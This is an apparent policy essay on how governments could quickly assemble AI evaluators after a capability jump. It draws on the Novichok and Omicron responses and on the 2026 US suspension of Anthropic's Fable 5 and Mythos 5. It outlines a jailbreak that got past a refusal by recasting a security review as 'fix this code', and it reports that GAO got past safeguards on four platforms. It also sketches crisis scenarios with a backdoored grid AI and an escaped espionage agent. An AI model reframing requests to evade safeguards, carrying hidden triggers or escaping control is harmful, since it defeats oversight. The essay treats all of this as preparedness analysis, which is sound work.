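# How governments could assemble qualified AI evaluators within days of a sudden capability jump

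## What a government must find out in the first days, and why it may need outside help

Developers of advanced AI systems find out what a new model can do largely by testing it after training, and the results sometimes surprise them. A capability jump is a sudden, larger than expected increase in what the most advanced systems can do. For example, a new model might find software flaws far better than its predecessors did, or give competent help with dangerous laboratory work. A government that learns of such a model may have only days to choose whether to restrict it, warn hospitals and power grid operators, alert other states, or do nothing. If it restricts the model needlessly, it stops the company's launch and makes its own next warning harder to believe. Failing to act on a real danger may be impossible to correct later, because nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numerical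 parameters that make up the trained system) are public.

Ministers cannot make that choice well from the developer's announcement alone. They depend on evaluators, who can design, run and interpret tests of what an advanced AI system can do and how it behaves. A government's permanent evaluators are its standing team. If that team is too small or lacks the right specialism, the government can quickly add outside experts for a few weeks or months. This is called a surge.

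In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) described an early version of this problem for the US federal government. They split preparedness into detecting a threat, escalating it to senior officials who recognise it as one, and responding. They thought officials might have only days or weeks to respond in an emergency. In one of their scenarios, an AI system speeds up AI research until its developer loses control of it. Their plan for the first 48 hours is to halt the system's development, secure its weights, and call a meeting of AI experts and national security experts. The plan leaves open who those experts are and what they do after the meeting.

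The US government has since set up part of what it would need. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold, and developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other selected partners. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, an analysis by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a jump in biological capability alone would not bring a model under the arrangement. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published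 it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Staffing looks worse. The main US evaluation body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

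### The steps of a rapid assessment

Evaluators first need access to the model. This can range from the public interface to versions without safeguards, and the level of access limits what they can later claim. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies gave government testers such access voluntarily, and it remains voluntary under the 2026 order. The order also attaches conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, which lawyers and security engineers have to settle with the company. If those negotiations begin on the day of the alarm, the evaluators may spend the week waiting, but an agreement signed months before can make this one of the faster steps.

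Someone then has to choose what to test for, since a few days will not cover everything. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, offer a usable starting list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- advanced hacking
- deception, persuasion and manipulation
- autonomy, which includes long-term planning and a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help

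Many of the experts Wasil and colleagues interviewed complained that existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Choosing which abilities to test for requires a threat modeller, who reasons from an ability to the harm somebody could do with it. Wasil and colleagues warn that this skill only partly overlaps with technical knowledge of AI. Agencies can make the choice in a morning if they have already agreed on a list of dangerous abilities, but otherwise they will lose time arguing about it.

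Running existing tests mostly takes engineers and computing power, and engineers can speed it up by running many tests at once. Writing new tests is slower. CAISI and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing services to AI developers, announced a partnership in February 2025. Their first joint benchmark (a standardised test for AI models), described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, came out in October 2026. It consists of 600 chemistry questions that experts curated and evaluators with doctorates reviewed. The questions themselves took less than the full twenty months, but writing and checking that many takes more than a week. Scale's head of policy stressed that the questions had to be ones no model had seen, because models learn widely distributed tests and then score too well on them. He has a product to promote, but the point is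 sound. The best of roughly 30 models got about 67 percent right. If a new model scored 98 percent, the evaluators would know that the test was too easy for it but would have little idea by how much.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, computing time or further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that abilities may emerge later through scaffolding (software around the model that lets it use tools and work through a task in stages) or other improvements made after training. Elicitation needs engineers with recent hands-on experience of the most advanced models, and it has no clear stopping point because another technique might always have worked.

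Evaluators can sometimes show within hours that a model can do something dangerous, but the claim that it cannot gets stronger only with the time and skill they have spent trying. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit body, got past the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms in spring 2026 and obtained information usable in an attack from each in under 12 hours of testing. Finding nothing in that time would have been weak evidence that the platforms were safe. The investigators were defeating refusals, which is a narrower task than bringing out a model's full ability, and GAO said that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

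Specialists have to judge what the model produced. GAO's scenarios involved an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, and its investigators could not safely test either plan by carrying it out. They relied on research, surveillance and consultations with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable, though success would also depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms had supplied. A biologist or an experienced hacker can read a model's output in an afternoon, but a laboratory experiment to settle a disputed point can't be rushed. Practitioners inside and outside the US government, interviewed by the Institute for Law & AI for its report *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), said that world-class expertise in both AI and a second relevant field is exceedingly rare. People who have both also translate between colleagues who know only one of the fields.

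Someone with statistical training and no wish to please should then write a statement of uncertainty. GAO accepted three limits on its own exercise that Anthropic had raised: the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons between platforms. A rapid assessment will nearly always share the first two. The third may matter more, because "much more capable than its predecessors" is a comparison, and evaluators can make it only if they ran the older models through the same tests under similar conditions. GAO's report is dated 16 October, months after the testing. A government with only days has to skip most of the checking done in that time, so the statement should list the tests that nobody had time to run.

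The last step is to brief a decision maker. Wasil and colleagues worried that a staff member with an alarming report might not know whom to tell, and that a senior official might dismiss it for lack of background knowledge. Their example was a model good at AI research, whose danger is not obvious to a non-specialist. The briefer therefore has to understand the tests and already have the decision maker's trust, which takes longer than a week to build.

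The US government has not settled who that person would be. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The Associated Press later reported that the White House had asked officials at the center to report to it informally. Supporters expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute unwelcome findings. A short reporting line from tester to president saves time in an emergency but leaves fewer people in a position to notice that the tester is wrong or under pressure.

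Mingyan Liu makes a related objection to the NSA's role in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The agency's director controls both the standard and the verdict on each model, and the process includes no outsider with the technical knowledge to catch errors. She would bring in federally funded research centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements and take no money from the developers they would assess. Liu concedes that the extra layer would take time but thinks the delay is manageable, since the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and staff. That seems right for a 30-day window, but in a one-week alarm it would work only if the centres tested the model alongside the NSA instead of reviewing its results afterwards.

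### Assessment, investigation and containment

Emergency plans tend to conflate assessment, investigation and containment. Assessment determines what a model could do, whether or not anyone has yet done it. Investigation reconstructs what has already happened, and containment stops the harm from spreading. The seven hypothetical crises in the Institute for Law & AI's report show how the work differs. In one, hackers steal and circulate a model with strong biological design skills, and the experts' most immediate job is to assess how much danger its wide availability creates. In another, a hostile state has planted a hidden trigger in the AI system that defends a power grid, and the experts investigate what went wrong by examining logs and the model's supply chain. In a third, an AI espionage agent escapes onto the open internet, and the experts help contain it by looking for patterns of behaviour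 that would let the authorities find its copies and cut off their computing power.

The legal needs also differ. An assessor can do a good deal with a working copy of the model, but an investigator needs records that belong to companies and victims, and containment may require the power to shut something down. Wasil and colleagues wanted three things done in 48 hours. The first two are containment, and officials would be doing them before anyone had finished an assessment. That may be the right order when delay is dangerous, but it means officials will often use the assessors' first findings to decide whether to keep a restriction already in place.

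The Institute for Law & AI sorts the necessary experts into eight categories, and only one, model evaluation and adversarial testing, appears in its staffing for all seven crises it considers. If an attack revealed a capability jump, the people investigating the attack and the people assessing the new capability would compete for the same evaluators in the same week.

### The case for a surge, and the reply

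The Institute for Law & AI gives several reasons for preparing a surge instead of relying on permanent staff. Keeping hundreds of specialists at near-private-sector salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and federal pay ceilings would probably rule it out. CAISI's entire allocation, divided among 200 people, would come to $50,000 each, with nothing left for computing. Knowledge in this field also goes out of date quickly, and the people with the most current knowledge are those working on the newest models, mostly outside government. A surge lets the government call biologists for one emergency and hackers for the next. It is also faster, since ordinary federal hiring takes months, while a prepared government could call people in within days or weeks.

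The cost argument seems the strongest of these, at least for the United States. The argument from current knowledge is weaker than it looks. It shows only that the government needs regular contact with people at the frontier, and a permanent team that tests every major model before release would also have some of that contact.

One objection to a surge is that newcomers need someone in place to receive them, and much of the evidence for this comes from the same report. Its interviewees said that people on short postings struggle in organising roles such as project management and leadership, so established staff may have to learn those roles. Specialists typically take far longer to develop a shared technical language than a crisis lasts. Hiring managers often lack the technical knowledge to recruit and judge specialists quickly. An official who cannot tell a good evaluator from a poor one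 will also be unable to tell a sound result from an artefact of a badly built test, and will have nobody to ask except the people whose work is in question.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers some tentative support. The researchers considered which government functions a generally competent state could use in time, without specific preparation, across a range of AI crises. They judged that 12 of the 13 functions they rated, including verification, would be hard to improvise. These are the team's own ratings, at most two per function, and they cover only a fifth of the planned 65 functions, so the figure is closer to informed opinion than to measurement. It also counts only against an improvised surge, which the Institute for Law & AI does not propose. Perhaps more usefully, the researchers judged that existing agencies could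 absorb part of a biological or cyber crisis, but much less of one in which people lose control of an AI system. If that is right, a government short of evaluators should look first for people who understand the models, since it may already employ capable biologists and security specialists.

The work of an assessment could be divided between newcomers and a standing team. Newcomers can run tests, carry out elicitation and judge results in their own field within days of arriving, if somebody gives them a working system and a defined question. Access, the choice of what to test and the final briefing depend on agreements and relationships that newcomers don't have. A government that relied only on newcomers would probably get many test results that nobody inside could vouch for, while one that relied only on a standing team would get a few results it could trust, in whichever fields the team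 happened to cover.

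## How other fields identified new threats within days: Novichok in 2018 and Omicron in 2021

Chemists and virologists have already identified unfamiliar dangers within days, which is close to what a government would ask of AI evaluators. British scientists did it after the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018, and scientists in southern Africa did it with the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021. In both cases, the people who identified the threat already had the job, the instruments and the contacts. They and others took weeks longer to estimate how much harm would follow, and the early estimates were less reliable.

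### Salisbury, March 2018

At about 15:45 on Sunday 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia fell seriously ill on a bench in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had come to Britain in a prisoner exchange. The symptoms first looked like opiate poisoning, according to Lord Hughes's public inquiry into a death that followed from the attack (*Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, 2025). By that evening, public information about Skripal's past had made an attack a real possibility, but investigators also had to consider an accident, a domestic crime, or poison that the victims had taken themselves.

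Laboratory tests then identified the poison in stages. Nerve agents block enzymes that the body uses to control its nerve signals, and a test can detect this without identifying the substance. By about 04:00 on Tuesday, some 36 hours after the collapse, testing strongly suggested an organophosphate (the chemical family that includes nerve agents) or something similar. Specialists can then look for chemical traces of particular agents. According to the timeline in Counter Terrorism Policing's *Salisbury Amesbury Investigation Update 5 September 2018* (2018), the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) confirmed a nerve agent on Wednesday 7 March. On Monday 12 March, eight days after the poisoning, the government announced that it was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret.

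The chemists already worked at Dstl's Porton Down site, which by luck is close to Salisbury. The site also contains the only British laboratory approved by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that administers the treaty banning such weapons. Chemists already knew something about Novichoks, because Russian scientists had disclosed the programme many years earlier and researchers in several countries had since identified particular members of the group. A laboratory without that background might have detected the effect on the enzymes but struggled to identify the cause.

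The surge was in the volume of work. In *Experts in security, at home and abroad*, Lovegrove (2018), the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, writes that Dstl's experts worked in shifts to advise police and soldiers around the clock. A team that normally processed about 40 blood samples a week did up to 100 tests a day, mostly to protect the people working at the contaminated sites. Dstl's *Salisbury nerve agent attack 2018* reports that over 350 staff worked on this attack and the later poisoning in Amesbury over the course of a year. Both accounts come from the organisations responsible and are generous with praise, but it is hard to dispute that an employer with more than 3,000 scientists and technical specialists could find the extra people internally. CAISI does not have the budget to do the same.

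International confirmation was much slower. Britain asked the OPCW for help on 14 March. According to OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018), an advance team arrived on 19 March and the full team two days later. The team took blood from the two Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill, and collected samples from the contaminated sites. The sealed samples reached the OPCW's own laboratory on 23 March. Staff divided each one in front of a British expert, gave Britain a portion, and sent the rest to four outside laboratories whose names the OPCW withheld from its member states.

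The result came on 12 April, 39 days after the poisoning and 20 days after the samples arrived. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed the British identification and noted the chemical's high purity. Britain had already told the OPCW team what the substance was, and the team had reviewed the British data, so it was checking an identification, which should be faster than making one. It was still a real check because it used fresh samples and separate laboratories. Britain told the OPCW's council on 18 April that all four laboratories had detected the agent (*OPCW Executive Council meeting*).

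Identifying the chemical did not show who had made it. In early April the head of Porton Down said that his analysts had not identified the precise source (Firstpost, *UK lab says it hasn't identified 'precise source' of nerve agent*, 2018). The government had already concluded on 12 March that Russia was highly likely to be responsible, based on the chemistry, Russia's past production of Novichoks and its record of assassinations. Lovegrove credits Dstl's work with enabling an unequivocal attribution, which rather overstates the role of the chemistry.

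It also took time to find where the victims had been exposed to the poison. Investigators could not ask them because both were unconscious or heavily sedated. Sampling of Skripal's house began on 9 March and found low levels in some rooms and more just inside the front door. On 16 March investigators tested the outside of the door and found by far the highest contamination of the investigation, mainly around the handle. Police confirmed the door as the main source on 28 March. Precautions against cross-contamination and against poisoning the people taking samples slowed the investigation.

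The hardest question was whether anyone else was in danger. On 7 March, before anyone knew where the poison had come from, officials announced that the risk to the public was low. Two days later Britain's emergency science committee considered the possibility of undiscovered sites and reached the same view. On 30 June Dawn Sturgess sprayed herself with what she thought was perfume at her partner's home in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury. The bottle contained Novichok, and she died on 8 July. Later British tests, which took longer than the OPCW's laboratories had been allowed, found it highly likely that the poison came from the same batch as the one used in March. The average resident's risk may still have been low, but the scientists could describe the molecule exactly without being able to tell how much of it was left or where it was.

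### Omicron, November 2021

The first clue to Omicron came from routine testing. A common laboratory test for the coronavirus looks for three of its genes. In mid-November 2021, staff at Lancet Laboratories, a private diagnostics company in South Africa, noticed positive samples in which the test did not detect one of the three. An earlier variant had produced the same pattern, so the pattern alone could not show that the variant was new. On 19 November the company sequenced eight of the samples and found an unusually large number of mutations. Scientists in Botswana were independently finding the same thing, and South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases sequenced more samples over the next few days.

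South Africa reported a new coronavirus variant to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 24 November 2021. Two days later the WHO named it Omicron and classed it as a variant of concern. The earliest confirmed sample known at that point dated from 9 November. The first sequences came about ten days after that, and the global alert about a week later. As in the Novichok case, the scientists were already at work. South Africa had set up a national sequencing network in 2020, and a shared international database let anyone compare the new genome with those of earlier variants.

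At the end of November, researchers had Omicron's sequence and some informed guesses. Several of the mutations had helped earlier variants evade antibodies, so researchers expected Omicron to do the same, and fast-rising case numbers around Johannesburg suggested that it spread easily. Nobody could say how large either effect was. The first laboratory data came on 7 December from Alex Sigal's group at the Africa Health Research Institute in Durban, which tested blood plasma from 12 vaccinated people against live virus. The plasma neutralised Omicron about 41 times less well than an early strain. The group later revised that figure to about 22, a smaller effect in the same direction.

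Severity took longer still to assess, because infected people take time to become ill enough for hospital. Many early patients were also young or already had some immunity, which could make any variant look mild. On 16 December, researchers at Imperial College London reported no evidence that Omicron was less severe than Delta, then the dominant variant, but cautioned that they had very little hospital data. Six days later, with more cases, Imperial researchers estimated that people with Omicron were 40 to 45 percent less likely to spend a night or more in hospital than those with Delta. A government that ignored the caution in the first report would have overestimated Omicron's severity.

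### Identifying a threat and estimating its consequences

Identifying a threat means establishing what it is, but estimating its consequences also requires knowing how many people will encounter it, what they will do, and how well existing defences work. Evaluators identify an AI capability when they show that a model can do something specific, such as break into well-defended software without human help. The harm depends on who gets the model, how much they could already do without it, and how quickly defenders can repair the weaknesses it finds.

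The table counts days from the first patients in Salisbury, and from the earliest Omicron sample known when the alert went out.

| Step | Salisbury | Omicron | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Day 3 (nerve agent), day 8 (Novichok) | About day 10 (sequence) | Evaluators show that the model can do a specific dangerous thing |
| Outside confirmation or alert | Day 39 (OPCW) | Day 17 (WHO) | A second team gets the same result from the same version |
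| Effect measured in the laboratory | Already known from earlier research on nerve agents | Day 28 (antibodies) | Trials of how much the model helps people, or how well it beats real defences |
| Consequences for the public | Still open on day 118, when the Amesbury poisoning happened | Day 43 (severity) | An estimate of the harm likely once people have access |

Governments acted before the results in the lower rows of the table were available. Several closed their borders to travellers from southern Africa in the last week of November, when they had a sequence but no laboratory data. After Salisbury, more than 25 countries expelled over 150 Russian diplomats, according to Dstl. Most of the expulsions came in late March, before the OPCW had reported, although Dstl describes the OPCW's verification as critical to the response. Other governments evidently trusted the British identification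 enough to act on it. An AI evaluation body would need a similar reputation before its first emergency, because its early finding may be the only one available when ministers decide.

### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

The OPCW could confirm Porton Down's identification of the nerve agent because a chemical has a definite structure, and four laboratories that find the same structure have found the same chemical. Virologists can likewise compare genomes letter by letter. AI evaluators have no agreed reference like these. If two teams disagree about whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, they may have used different tasks, scoring, or amounts of computing time, and there is no outside standard for deciding who is right. This probably matters less for a dramatic finding, such as a working attack that anyone can inspect, than for a claim that a model falls just short of a threshold.

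Access to the material being tested also differs. British police controlled the contaminated sites and could give samples to whomever they chose, and Lancet Laboratories had the swabs on its own premises. The developer of an advanced AI model controls access to it and can change the model between one day's tests and the next. Evaluators could borrow the OPCW's practice of dividing each sample under supervision. The developer would give two teams the same frozen version with the same settings, and both teams would record what they received. This would require few resources, but the developer has to agree to it.

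The most awkward difference is that a model's measured ability depends on how skilfully evaluators elicit it, whereas a substance's identity does not depend on how skilfully chemists handle it once they have enough. The search for the source in Salisbury is a closer parallel. Investigators spent a good deal of time on a car park ticket machine that turned out to be clean. At the house, they found only modest contamination until they tested the outside of the front door. Had they stopped after sampling the rooms, their readings would have been accurate, but they would have badly underestimated the contamination. Similarly, evaluators can accurately report that a model failed their tests and still underestimate what it can do.

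Other differences favour AI. Evaluators can run thousands of copies of a model at once, without wearing protective suits, growing a virus or flying a team to The Hague with blood samples. If a developer cooperates and the tests already exist, AI evaluators might need only hours for an identification that took Porton Down days. This speed advantage is smaller for the lower rows of the table. Omicron's severity became clear only as people fell ill, and more sequencing machines would not have sped this up. Likewise, running more copies of a model reveals little about what thousands of strangers would do with it, or how fast hospitals would install a security update.

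### How far two fast cases can be trusted

Novichok and Omicron show that specialists can identify a new threat in about a week under very good conditions. Both threats belonged to families that specialists had studied closely, and both turned up near people equipped to recognise them. The same goes for another quick result from Dstl, whose explosives laboratory identified the materials used in the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing in less than 36 hours, according to Lovegrove. Because the two main cases were picked for their speed, they don't show how long identification usually takes. No government had to find the specialists first in any of the three cases, so they also don't show how long identification would take if one did.

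The Amesbury poisoning is a useful check because it involved the same chemical and laboratory as in March. Paramedics reached Dawn Sturgess on the morning of Saturday 30 June, and her partner, Charlie Rowley, fell ill that afternoon. Rowley was a known drug user, but Sturgess was not. On Sunday a hospital consultant told Wiltshire Police that the cause might be an organophosphate, alone or in combination with drugs. On Monday the police issued a warning to local drug users. By Thursday 5 July Porton Down had confirmed Novichok, according to the Home Secretary's statement to Parliament, *Amesbury nerve agent incident*. Searchers found the bottle it came from on 11 July.

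The laboratory identified the agent sooner than it had in March, as one would expect the second time. But before that, the police had based their public warning on the more familiar explanation, a day after a doctor had suggested the correct one. Opiates had been the first guess in Salisbury too, but Skripal's history quickly gave people a reason to doubt it. Nothing comparable was known about Sturgess or Rowley. An AI company could make the same kind of mistake if its engineers assumed that a model's unexpected success on a test was a scoring error, as it often is, and so delayed calling the evaluators on standby.

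## The US response to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026

When a warning about an AI model reached the White House in June 2026, the US government already had evaluators, who had apparently tested the model. Within about a day, the government restricted that model and a closely related one. How much the evaluators influenced that decision is still disputed.

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI systems, developed both models. In April it had introduced Mythos, which can find unknown software flaws and link them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release and first gave it to 12 US technology and financial firms, through a programme called Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes an improvised official response in which the White House hastily set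 up a task force and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and other essential systems, still had no access to the model.

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Officials already knew that the underlying model was dangerous, so in the June dispute they had to judge the narrower question of whether Fable's safeguards worked.

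### From release to withdrawal, 9 to 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week, found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the warning reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about another subject with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, and also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

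Accounts of the next day conflict. Officials told Axios that they had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak because he did not think it was serious (Semafor, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

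The order came at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it needed government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

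Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that he gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

Some of the pressure for controls predated Amazon's finding. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, describe a dispute over who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was nevertheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's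 report may therefore have triggered the order without being its main cause.

### The technical talks and the return of access

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington on Sunday 14 June. Monday's talks included the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, safeguards head Dave Orr, and Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for risks. CAISI took part, but reports disagree about who else did. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) said that Lutnick joined by telephone from a summit in France and that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, did not participate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Trump Officials Seek Deal on Restoring Powerful Model Access* reported roughly the reverse for Monday. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement.

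Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report on the jailbreak. Her account, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, describes a modest experiment. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, it did. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Moussouris thought this should never have led to an export control. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026).

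In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes running the comparison that was central to the dispute. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat the test, and Moussouris's account also supports the result.

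Anthropic still changed its safeguards. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was publicly available again the next day. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and future releases,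 and report malicious activity.

By then the administration was examining a second company's model. Also on 26 June, OpenAI said it would limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to a handful of government-approved partners. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic moves toward deal with U.S. to lift curbs on AI models* (2026) reports that officials worried about the model's capabilities had pressured the company to do so. In a public statement quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government later approved the model, but it remains unclear who had assessed it for the officials making that decision.

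### How much the assessments influenced the decisions

The US government had examined Fable before its launch. Anthropic lists it and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) among those who together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports only that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that CAISI's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. CAISI's findings are not public.

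Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the export controls, and attributes the controls to a struggle among people close to the president. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* lists Bessent, Cairncross, Lutnick, an under secretary of commerce and three White House aides as participants in the discussions. None of the seven works as an AI evaluator, which partly supports Transformer's conclusion, but one of them may have had CAISI's results.

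Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, has given Congress a different account. At a House hearing that S&P Global (2026) covered in July, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He also said the government makes independent assessments of frontier models.

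This is the strongest official evidence that an assessment mattered, but it is limited. Kessler identified the office responsible for assessment, but in the reported exchange he did not say when CAISI had examined the jailbreak or what it had concluded. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require for a letter of this kind. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, therefore had no formal chance to ask for the evidence.

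We Got This Covered, an entertainment site and a weak source for this, reports that a senior White House official said another agency, the NSA, had verified Amazon's findings. That is plausible, since the NSA has the skills. But nobody seriously disputed that the technique worked, so confirming it would not have settled the disagreement, which was over whether the technique gave attackers anything they could not get from other models.

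CAISI's work probably had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Jacobs, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, describes that testing as part of the process of restoring access. If Anthropic has summarised CAISI's view fairly, this is awkward for the government, which had found the original safeguards inadequate on 12 June. Politics also mattered. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The Los Angeles Times reported on 26 June that the release was waiting for officials across the administration to agree. The good test result may have made it possible to lift the controls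 without determining when that happened.

The government may still have been right to ask for a pause. Thezvi thought Amazon's finding was trivial, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when asked. He argued that the White House needs the power to demand this and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency, but that somebody then has to examine the claim. That seems right. A precautionary withdrawal on a Friday night would have been easy to defend if evaluators had reported that Sunday, but the restrictions on Fable lasted two and a half weeks.

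### CAISI as the standing team

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its current name in June 2025, when Lutnick directed it more towards national security and foreign AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It tests new models under voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates foreign models, and is supposed to coordinate other federal agencies on AI risks. IFP also lists tasks from the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, including bringing AI experts into government, writing standards and monitoring the state of the technology. The plan only makes recommendations, and no statute sets out CAISI's duties.

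In July 2026 the team had less than a third as many staff as UK AISI, according to Transformer. But people in the field think it has some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. Fall took over after the White House removed a director four days into the job in April 2026, but by November the post had no permanent holder.

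Published figures for CAISI's budget differ mainly because some include a loan. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year. It also had a $10 million loan, spread over the 2025 and 2026 budget years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. IFP and Transformer give a figure of $15 million, which is the appropriation plus half the loan. The Associated Press gave the allocation as $10 million in November, probably because the loan period had ended with the 2026 budget year on 30 September.

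| Annual amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026, and the November figure |
| About $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half of the loan |
| $20 million | Level in the AI Security and Innovation Act |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a CAISI that does only the basics |
| $27 million | The president's request for the 2027 budget year |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything in the Action Plan |
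| $100 million | Level in the draft Great American AI Act |

IFP wants a larger CAISI, so its totals are partly advocacy, but its staffing costs are easy to follow. It budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, without any computing power.

Two bills would change CAISI's position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write CAISI's existing role into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST. A House procedural rule kept members from providing more than $20 million, as they had wanted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that at this level of funding CAISI could do roughly what it does now, a little better. The more ambitious Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would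 make CAISI a separate body within Commerce that licenses private auditors of AI companies. As of July they had not introduced the bill, and it had lost most of its Democratic support over a provision overriding state AI laws.

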